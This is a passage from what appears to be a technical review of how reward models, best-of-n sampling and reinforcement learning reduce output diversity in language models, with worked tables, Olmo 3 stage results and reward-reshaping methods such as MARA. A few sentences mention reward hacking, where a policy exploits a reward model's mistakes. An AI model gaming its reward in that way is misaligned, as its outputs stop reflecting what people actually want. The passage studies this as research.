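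The table applies the expression to a reference model with a very large number of equally likely answers. The third column is the effective number of answers as a share of the original number. The last column is n/(n + 1), the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues derive for the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer outscores a fresh one from the reference model.

| n | KL divergence | Effective share of answers left | Win rate |
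|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

If a model could write a million equally likely summaries, best-of-16 would leave the equivalent of 160,000. Users would rarely see the same text twice, but the remaining texts could express fewer ideas than the original million.

### Only the order of the scores matters

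The reward affects best-of-n only through u, which depends on how the answers rank. Suppose a reference model gives ten answers equally often, with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Best-of-4 returns the top answer unless all four draws miss it, so that answer's share is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The table compares best-of-4 with the optimal policy, before and after a developer multiplies every score by ten.

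| Method | Top answer | Second | Third | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 25% | 17% | 5.3 |
| Best-of-4, scores × 10 | 34% | 25% | 17% | 5.3 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 63% | 23% | 9% | 2.8 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1, scores × 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | practically 0% | 1.0 |

A reward model that overstates the margins between answers does no harm in best-of-n, as long as it ranks the answers correctly. Best-of-n also has no β that a developer could set too low for the scale of the scores.

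Best-of-n still does harm when the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers use bullet points and the reward model ranks all of them above the rest. Best-of-16 would use bullet points in 81% of its replies, and best-of-64 in 99.9%. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also emphasize that best-of-n depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. They study a smoothed version, soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks an answer other than the highest-scoring one. Smoothing reduced over-optimization, where a higher score no longer means a better answer, and it helped most when the reward model was poor. But soft best-of-n uses the sizes of the scores to set the probability of picking each answer, so their scale matters again.

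Best-of-n's disregard for margins is also a drawback when the margins are correctly small. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and every coffee answer scores slightly higher than every tea answer because 60% of people prefer coffee. Best-of-16 would suggest tea only when all 16 draws were tea, or about once in 65,000 replies. Reinforcement learning's optimal policy would suggest tea 40% of the time at β = 1 and 1.7% of the time at β = 0.1. In this case, best-of-n loses far more variety than reinforcement learning would at its optimum.

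Real scores also depend on wording, so a well-written answer in favour of tea may outscore a clumsy one in favour of coffee. If the scores depended only on wording, and the answers for both drinks were equally well written, best-of-16 would pick better writing without changing the split between the drinks.

Exact ties in reward also don't reduce diversity, provided the developer breaks them at random. In the task where most training runs ended up writing only 1 or only 2, best-of-n would discard the badly formatted replies and keep both numbers in the same proportions as the reference model. Best-of-n never updates the model, so a lucky sample can't influence later ones.

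### Comparing methods at the same distance

The ten-answer example isn't a fair comparison yet, because the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has moved about twice as far from the reference model as best-of-4, measured by KL divergence. It also earns a higher average score. Matching each method with a counterpart at nearly the same distance gives a different picture:

| Method | Top three answers | Average score | KL divergence | Effective number |
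|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 34%, 25%, 17% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 5.3 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.2 | 40%, 24%, 15% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 5.3 |
| Best-of-9 | 61%, 25%, 9% | 0.84 | 1.27 | 2.8 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 63%, 23%, 9% | 0.84 | 1.26 | 2.8 |

The effective numbers match because the reference model gives all ten answers equally often. A policy's entropy is then log 10 minus its KL divergence from the reference model, so two policies with the same divergence have the same entropy. The optimal policy has, by definition, the smallest divergence for its average reward. So when all answers start out equally likely, best-of-n can't be more varied than an optimal policy with the same average reward.

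When the reference model gives some answers more often than others, two methods that move the same distance from it can leave different amounts of variety. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with three answers, which it gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these shares to 1%, 65% and 34%. If the reward for each answer is its win rate against the reference model, the optimal policy at the same distance has shares of 4%, 55% and 41%. The effective number of answers is 2.3 for the optimal policy and 2.0 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues note that the two methods can produce very different distributions here, even though their trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence are strikingly close.

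*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also cites a proof that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty become equivalent in the limit under certain conditions. If best-of-n leaves much more variety in practice, it is probably because developers push reinforcement learning much further from the reference model, or because training ends up at a narrower policy than the formula predicts.

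The first reason involves compute, because best-of-n needs about 400 draws per reply to reach a KL divergence of 5 and about 60,000 to reach 10. Reinforcement learning can move a model that far without increasing the compute needed for each reply. A developer who compares best-of-16 with a trained policy at a divergence of 10 will probably find that best-of-n is more varied, but a policy trained to a smaller divergence might be equally varied.

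### What the main experiment measured

The main experimental comparison dates from 2023 and uses models that are now old. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most early RLHF work used. Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model.

Best-of-16's across-prompt diversity was similar to or higher than the supervised model's on both the word-based and embedding-based measures, while PPO's was slightly lower. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred best-of-16's summaries to human-written ones more often than it preferred PPO's, on both Reddit posts and news articles. However, PPO scored higher than best-of-16 in a separate instruction-following test.

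Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT models of five sizes, this time using best-of-64. The table gives their embedding diversity scores.

| Model size | Per prompt: supervised | Per prompt: PPO | Across prompts: supervised | Across prompts: best-of-64 | Across prompts: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
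| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The tables report diversity for best-of-64 only across prompts, not per prompt. The per-prompt figures would matter most here, because PPO's large losses were all per prompt. Even across prompts, best-of-64 has no consistent advantage over PPO. It was more varied at three model sizes, equal at one and slightly less varied at the largest.

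Across-prompt scores are a poor substitute for per-prompt scores, because a model that always gave the same summary of a given post could still score well across prompts. The largest PPO model was close to doing this. Its across-prompt score equaled the supervised model's, but its per-prompt score was only 0.06.

A per-prompt score of 0.06 means the 16 summaries of a post were almost identical in meaning. Because of the limit on best-of-n, best-of-64 could give nearly identical summaries 90% of the time only if the reference model already produced them about 3.5% of the time and the reward model ranked nearly all of them above the rest. This could happen for posts with one obvious summary, but it seems unlikely for most. Best-of-64 therefore probably kept more per-prompt variety than PPO, although this is an inference, not a measurement.

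The reward models may also have been too weak to be typical. Kirk and colleagues checked the three smallest sizes and found that reward models trained with most of their layers frozen, as in the main experiments, ranked pairs correctly only 48–54% of the time, which is close to guessing. PPO still removed more than two-thirds of the per-prompt embedding diversity at these sizes. Apparently, a reward can greatly narrow a policy even when it contains little information about what people prefer.

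Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model can't fully explain PPO's loss of across-prompt diversity, since best-of-16 used the same reward model and showed no such loss. That is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the optimization went wrong. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the reward scores, while PPO, run here with a β of 0.05, also responds to the size of the gaps between them. Given those scores, even a perfectly optimized policy could have become much narrower than best-of-16.

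Raising β made PPO's answers less varied instead of more, which is separate evidence that PPO didn't reach the optimal policy. Both the strength of the reward and the optimization may therefore have contributed to the lower diversity.

Sampling temperature also complicates the comparison. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often. Kirk and colleagues drew the candidates for best-of-16 at a temperature of 0.7, but they describe sampling at a temperature of 1 for their diversity measurements. If the best-of-16 summaries in the diversity test were sampled at 0.7, their scores underestimate how varied they would have been at 1.

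Later theoretical work, including papers by Beirami and colleagues and by Aminian and colleagues, mainly analyses reward, win rate and KL divergence. A clearer experiment would use one supervised model and one reward model at the same temperature, with several values of n and β. It would compare the per-prompt diversity of best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same average reward, then at the same KL divergence. It should also count distinct ideas, because best-of-n could leave thousands of possible wordings while favouring a single idea.

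### Why a correct ranking is enough for best-of-n

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the best of the n draws. Reinforcement learning also needs enough reward variance, without which the model learns slowly even when the ranking is perfect.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The inaccurate model succeeds by giving one good answer a much higher score than all the others, even though it ranks most of the rest wrongly.

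A test of this on a language model used a strong reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. A second version of that reward model kept the same rankings but squeezed the scores closer together. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained with the squeezed version and with five ordinary reward models, after all the rewards were put on the same scale.

| Reward model | Pairs of the policy's own answers ranked correctly | Reward variance |
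|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reward models | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
| Squeezed version | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed version improved the policy's true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across all the reward models tested, including the original stand-in, the increase in true reward over the first pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. High variance helped only up to a point, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models than under the stand-in, and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes.

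Moving the scores of several good stories closer together might protect variety in reinforcement learning, but best-of-n would still pick the top-scoring story. To make best-of-n treat stories with nearly equal scores as equal, a developer has to change their ranking, for example by rounding the scores so that they tie exactly.

A more accurate reward model may also help preserve variety in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. A policy that stays closer to the reference model may keep more of its variety, although the researchers didn't measure this.

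### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Developers can avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a model to produce the kind of answers best-of-n would choose. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as a close relative of best-of-n, they generate and score answers the same way, then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. Beirami and colleagues cite Meta's open model Llama 2 as an example of fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs, and they also cite several later methods for distilling best-of-n into a model.

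A model that imitated best-of-n perfectly would have the same output distribution, so it would keep the same variety while generating only one answer per reply. It would also keep the limit on how much more common an answer can become. In practice, an imitating model can lose that limit in several ways.

Repeating the process is the simplest. If a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-16 and then draws 16 answers from the new model, the winner is effectively the best of 256 original draws. After t perfect rounds, the result is best-of-n^t:

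| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | KL divergence | Effective share of answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.07% |

Each round requires only 16 draws per training example, so repeated imitation removes the computational limit that normally keeps n small. A developer could keep that limit in place by always drawing from the original model.

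A model fine-tuned to imitate best-of-n may do so imperfectly. The training data usually includes only one or a few winners for each prompt, and a model that memorizes them will repeat them. It has to learn the range of good answers by generalizing from other prompts. Sampling at a low temperature to produce the winners would also teach the model a narrower range of answers than the reference model produces.

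Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that targets best-of-n. As with rewards learned from best-of-n pairs, a reward of (n − 1) · log u does this at β = 1. Beirami and colleagues note that several distillation methods transform the reward using an answer's rank among the reference model's answers. The scale of the original scores then doesn't matter, so overstated margins still do no harm. But training the policy by reinforcement again exposes it to chance drift and to the growing lead of common answers.

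The diversity advantage therefore survives one round of perfect imitation, but theory alone can't determine how much of it remains in a real model. Beirami and colleagues don't compare the diversity of distilled models with that of best-of-n. Some training methods, such as the one in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), aim to make the best of several samples score well rather than to make every answer resemble a winner.

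### The price of sampling

Without distillation, producing 16 independent best-of-16 replies takes 256 generations and 256 passes through the reward model, while a trained policy needs 16 generations. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues wrote that developers generally avoided best-of-n for this reason. Lambert now says related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra compute on each answer.

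*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when people's preferences change, a developer using best-of-n only has to update the reward model, while other methods also require retraining the language model. Best-of-n also keeps the original model available, so the developer can lower n for stories and raise it for factual questions, which a distilled model doesn't allow.

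Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best continuation block by block, instead of choosing among complete answers, generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n about a tenth as large.

They also analyse rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. Answers that pass are as common relative to one another as they were in the reference model, so two good stories with slightly different scores remain equally common if they started that way. To match best-of-16's win rate of 94%, the threshold would have to accept the top 12% of answers, which takes 8.5 draws on average. The range of answers is somewhat smaller than with best-of-16, at an effective 12% of a large set of equally likely answers compared with 16%. The developer would also have to set the threshold separately for each prompt, because a reward model's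 scores aren't comparable between prompts.

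## How much of the diversity loss comes from the reward?

If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning are alike, the language model learns to give similar answers before a reward model scores anything. The optimizer can then reduce variety further even when the rewards are fair, as in the task where most runs ended up writing only 1 or only 2. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that faulty rewards contribute to collapse, but argue that they don't fully explain why it persists in carefully tuned training runs.

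If the reward is a minor cause, most of the diversity loss should occur before the reward-based stages of training, and changing the reward should have little effect on diversity.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Olmo 3's developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how diversity changed from stage to stage. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code, generating 16 answers to each prompt. The table gives the average embedding diversity left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

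| Line of models | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the Instruct line, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%.

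Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in the Think line to its training examples. Only two language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. The Instruct line also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its own supervised stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's.

Other experiments show that supervised training can narrow a model's outputs by itself. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), the entropy of the next token was 0.281 after the least supervised training, 0.184 after a moderate amount and 0.024 after the most. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that, after the same reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on more diverse solutions gave correct answers with more varied wording.

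Supervised examples can still carry the effects of a reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, so some of the 62% may come from the effect of its own rewards on the answers used as examples.

### What the later stages could still remove

The percentages also understate the effect of the later stages, because these can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. DPO removed 23 of the Instruct line's remaining 62 points, or 37%. Reinforcement learning then removed 13% of the rest on average, but 45% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

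DPO tests only an implicit reward, and Olmo 3's preference data were unusual. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, says that in every Think pair, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Nobody compared the two answers, so the labels contain no disagreement that would keep the reward margins small. A GPT model did judge some of the Instruct pairs.

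This difference in data might explain why DPO reduced variety more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point matters more, because the Think line already had little variety before DPO.

The reinforcement learning stage doesn't test a learned reward model either. Most of its rewards were verifiable. A language-model judge scored answers to general chat prompts, which made up about 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts. The developers also used no KL penalty and didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so we can learn little from this stage about what happens when a learned reward's margins are large relative to β, or when the algorithm magnifies small differences in reward.

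### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models were trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and on average they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce diversity much, at least with these rewards.

But these runs may have preserved variety partly because they changed the model little. On the grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% right on its first attempt, compared with 50–61% for the RL-Zero models and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. A fairer comparison would match the models on how much they had improved or how far they had moved from the base model.

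*DeReason* (2026) found a much larger effect in another experiment with verifiable rewards. When reinforcement learning started from a base model, token entropy fell from about 2.0 to below 0.10, mostly in the first 20 steps. A run that started from a supervised fine-tuned model began at about 0.30, fell more slowly and finished with higher entropy than the first run. Token entropy and embedding diversity measure different things, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but skipping supervised fine-tuning evidently doesn't guarantee varied outputs.

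How much diversity RL-Zero kept also depended on the reward. The run rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and the run rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards narrow a model more.

The scores for individual tasks make this pattern less convincing. In the instruction-following run, diversity fell by 45% on one set of open-ended instructions but more than doubled on a test of predicting program output, and the two changes largely cancel out in the average. A run with general rewards kept about 87% of its diversity, slightly less than the code run.

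Two runs with the same type of reward can also differ as much as two runs with different types. On the eight tasks that don't involve code, mathematics or factual questions, the instruction-following run kept 92% of the base model's diversity and the code run kept 85%. A second code run, trained for more steps, kept 94%. The training prompts also changed with the reward, because a reward for working code requires programming problems. The gap between 99% and 88% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the reward's effect.

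### An early dispute about human feedback

In early 2023, researchers disagreed about whether human-feedback training caused the narrowing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) described mode collapse as a fairly well-understood effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing one successful kind of output at the expense of others that may be equally good. An influential online post had reported mode collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Many readers took this as evidence about RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead.

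*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared this model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts, the base model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the other two. The post argued that RLHF's KL penalty should keep a model's entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. It also noted that the mathematical bound behind this argument might be too loose to matter in practice.

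One commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were strikingly alike, and that token entropy could miss this. A model might word each sentence of a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole answers, as many later studies have done. Conjecture had tried this, but the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

After OpenAI reported that RLHF had made GPT-4's confidence less accurate, Conjecture said this was an example of an RLHF model with lower entropy. It still saw no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cited four studies in which reinforcement learning had reduced diversity.

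The comparison between the two OpenAI models can't show how much the reward contributes, because both models learned from people's preferences. The model text-davinci-002 learned from samples that were selected using people's ratings, while the other model learned through a reward.

### Training with a learned reward model

Olmo 3 lost little diversity during reinforcement learning, but that result doesn't hold for every learned reward. In Kirk and colleagues' older summarization experiments, reinforcement learning removed most of the diversity among outputs for the same prompt.

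*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) studied a similar set-up more closely. It started from a supervised Pythia-2.8B model and trained it using GRPO, with a learned reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Over six passes through the data, the entropy of the first token in the model's answers fell steadily, and whole answers became more alike in meaning and style. The same happened with RLOO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't be the only cause.

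Tomihari links the fall in entropy mainly to samples with high rewards. After one pass of reinforcement learning, first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward half of a dataset and 2.44 for the low-reward half. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 5 and 11 equally likely first tokens.

This is weak evidence that high rewards caused the difference, because Tomihari doesn't compare the two groups before reinforcement learning. Responses to the high-reward prompts might already have had more predictable openings. For example, a simple factual question may be easy to answer well, and its answer may have only a few likely openings.

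Tomihari also offers an explanation that depends less on the reward. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, before it predicts the next token. When two texts have similar features, making a token more likely after one text tends to make it more likely after the other. In Pythia, the features of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A positive reward for a token that the policy already favours can therefore make that token more likely on many prompts at once.

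The proof doesn't establish that the policy must narrow overall, because it covers only one of the two parts of each update and negative rewards push in the opposite direction. If the explanation is right, though, the reward determines which samples training reinforces, and the similarity of the features spreads the effect.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that diversity loss similarly spread from one question to another. Reinforcement learning made models give fewer different answers even to questions they had not yet solved. A reward for correct answers is the same for every wrong answer, so the loss of diversity on these questions must have come from training on other questions.

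### What would isolate the reward model?

A clean experiment would train several copies of the same supervised model with the same prompts, optimizer and β, and change only the reward. One copy could use an ordinary reward model, and another could use the same reward model with smaller gaps between scores but the same ranking. A third could receive a new random score for each answer. Because those scores contain no information about the answers, any loss of diversity in the third copy would come from the optimization. Any further loss in the first copy would come from the learned reward.

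Researchers would have to repeat each run several times, because Olmo 3's two code runs differed so much. They should also compare the copies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because a reward that moves the policy further will probably make its outputs less diverse.

Runs that compare rewards also need to use the same optimizer settings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and varied only the number of off-policy updates, which reuse answers sampled from an earlier version of the policy. More of these updates lowered both the entropy and the variety of wording. Researchers who changed both the reward and this setting could easily attribute a loss of diversity to the wrong one.

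Several experiments come close to this design. Kirk and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the reward model fixed and changing the method. Razin and colleagues changed only the reward model, but they didn't measure diversity. Yue and Vance changed only the source of the verdicts, but their questions had short factual answers.

Two other experiments changed the reward and did measure variety. In the 1-or-2 task, after GX-Chen and colleagues reshaped the reward, the models in many runs kept producing both numbers. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trained language models to predict numerical values with GRPO, and compared a reward based on squared error with one designed to account for the distribution of the model's predictions. With the second reward, entropy stayed higher throughout training, and the predictions for a given input more often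 fell on both sides of the true value.

These results contradict the idea that the reward makes little difference. But they don't measure how much of the diversity loss comes from a learned reward model, because the rewards were calculated with fixed formulas rather than learned from preferences.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has most of what is needed to measure how much of the diversity loss comes from the reward. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the same recipe, using either fixed checks or a learned reward model. On questions with checkable answers, a model trained on chat prompts with the learned reward did about as well as the models trained with fixed checks, and on open-ended tasks it did much better. However, those scores measure quality rather than diversity, and the prompts differed between some of the runs. Repeating the experiment with the same prompts in every run and 16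 answers per prompt could show whether the learned reward's better answers are also less varied.

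## Can scores be reshaped to leave room for many good answers?

If the reward causes part of the diversity loss, changing the scores should prevent some of it. Developers can do this without retraining the reward model, by converting each score before using it to train the policy. Ideally, the conversion would shrink the gaps between good answers but keep the gap between good and bad ones, whereas raising β shrinks both. Prompt-aware utilities act earlier, while the reward model is still learning from rankings.

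### Smaller gains for answers that are already good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the reward r with

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_base(x)),

where r_base(x) is the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the σ term is the probability that people prefer y to the baseline, so u is the logarithm of that probability. It rises steadily while an answer is worse than the baseline, then levels off just below 0.

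Wang and colleagues derive the formula from their goal, which is for the policy to produce the reference model's answers on the condition that they are good. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the baseline. By Bayes' rule, the policy should multiply each answer's reference probability by its probability of being good. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(u/β), so at β = 1 the two match when u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

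The table compares pairs of answers that are equally likely under the reference model. It shows how many times as likely the better answer is as the worse one under the optimal policy.

| Chance of beating the baseline | Original, β = 1 | Transformed, β = 1 | Original, β = 0.1 | Transformed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% against 50% | 9 | 1.8 | 3.5 billion | 357 |
| 99% against 90% | 11 | 1.1 | 26 billion | 2.6 |
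| 99.9% against 99% | 10 | 1.01 | 11 billion | 1.09 |

Wang and colleagues base their argument on the last pair. People would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably, yet the original reward makes one ten times as likely as the other. Saturation removes nearly all of that difference in likelihood at β = 1 and at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, however, even the transformed reward would favour the better answer by about 8,500 to 1.

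The baseline determines which answers count as already good. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues aimed to set it at the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and used the scores to train two models, which predicted the mean and standard deviation of the scores for any prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the baseline.

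Using a baseline of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward unchanged, because Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point shared across prompts. If the baseline is too low for a prompt, the scores level off while the answers are still poor. If it is too high, the transformation does almost nothing, because the curve is nearly a straight line far below the baseline. Even at the baseline, it only halves a small difference between two scores. The transformation therefore preserves variety mainly among answers well above the baseline. With the baseline at the 85th percentile, two decent stories of roughly median quality would stay almost as far apart in score as before.

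Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model and found that the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence they compared. At similar divergences, it also led to fewer answers with very high or very low scores. That could mean many different answers of similar quality or many copies of one answer. They didn't measure diversity, so their results don't show which.

With the original harmlessness reward, the policy gave increasingly similar answers to different questions as it moved away from the reference model. Many of these answers told the user to talk to a therapist, doctor or other professional. The transformation made this advice much less common, and with the helpfulness reward it also made the policy less likely to format answers as lists.

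Wang and colleagues had to use a smaller β to reach the same KL divergence with transformed rewards, and a smaller β magnifies the remaining differences in reward. If all answers to a prompt start out equally likely, two policies with the same divergence on that prompt are equally varied. So a developer who lowers β to offset saturation could lose the variety that saturation would have preserved.

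The transformation can even favour one answer over another when their original total rewards are equal. Suppose a developer adds up the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer has a 90% chance of beating the baseline on each quality, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their original rewards have the same total. The transformed rewards make the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 400 times as likely at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they want answers that are both helpful and harmless. For a pair of qualities such as humour and suspense, it would disfavour stories that excel at only one.

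*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also supports limiting the reward. In its experiments with PPO, a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. These comparisons used win rates, so they don't show that a ceiling preserves more variety either.

### Equal probability for every good answer

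A more direct approach is to choose the distribution first and work out which rewards would produce it. Two answers are equally likely under the optimal policy when the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold, τ, are equally likely under that policy.

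In each batch of samples, MARA takes the answers with a reward of at least τ and picks the one that is most likely under the reference model. This is the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r_MARA(y) = r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives each good answer a weight of

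π_ref(y) · exp(r_MARA(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

The answer's own reference probability cancels, and what remains is the same for every good answer.

Suppose A and B are good answers, C is a bad one, and τ is 0.8:

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.01 | With MARA, either β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.9 | 85% | 0.07% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 1 | 15% | 99.93% | 50% |
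| C | 68% | 0 | 0.02% | practically 0% | under 0.02% |

A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.9. At β = 0.1, B's reward becomes 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 15, or 1.17. At β = 0.01, it becomes 0.93, which is lower than its original reward. With MARA, the optimal policy is equally likely to produce A or B at either value of β. Without it, the optimal policy favours A at β = 0.1 but almost never produces A at β = 0.01.

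During training with MARA, the reward minus the KL penalty for a good answer y is r(z) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(z)), which falls as the policy gives that answer more often. If one good answer becomes too common by chance, the objective pushes it back toward the same share as the other good answers, instead of toward its share under the reference model.

Inverse probability scaling also raises the rewards of rare answers, but Sinha and colleagues estimate rarity by counting how often an outcome appears in a group of samples. MARA estimates rarity from the reference model, so it can adjust the reward of a story that appears only once.

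### How well MARA works

In the 1-or-2 task, nearly all the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs wrote 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues found this improvement with both directions of KL, and the MARA runs matched the ordinary ones for correctness. Some MARA runs were still unbalanced, so a target with equal shares apparently doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

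The experiment with creative prompts is closer to ordinary use. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters scored the answers. After training, each model gave ten answers to each test prompt, and a different Skywork model provided the held-out reward.

| Training | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Lexical diversity | Embedding diversity |
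|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

The forward version produced 0.74 more kinds of answer than RLOO, and its held-out reward was 0.32 higher. Each difference is about twice its standard error if the two sets of results are independent. The reverse version's gain of 0.26 kinds of answer is well within the margin of error. Embedding diversity was nearly the same across the trained models and remained lower than in the untrained model.

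MARA's outputs earned higher held-out reward and slightly lower training reward, which suggests that MARA may have reduced over-optimization. But the two reward models belong to the same series and may reward the same traits, so human judgments would be a better test.

MARA's strongest results come from the version that uses forward KL, but the proof that MARA makes good answers equally likely assumes reverse KL. The cancellation in the proof depends on the exponential in the reverse KL formula. GX-Chen and colleagues show even coverage under both penalties in a simulation. They also describe a variant that replaces each good answer's reference probability, as well as its reward, with the anchor's. Under the forward KL formula, this would also make the good answers equally likely.

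The forward version of MARA leads the other by only 0.48 kinds of answer, about 1.4 standard errors. That is too little to settle whether reverse KL is responsible for the loss of diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss to reverse KL and trains toward an approximation of forward KL instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on models that design drug molecules, where the goal is to find many different high-scoring candidates with 10,000 evaluations. On one task, MARA raised the number of unique molecules above the lower quality threshold from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

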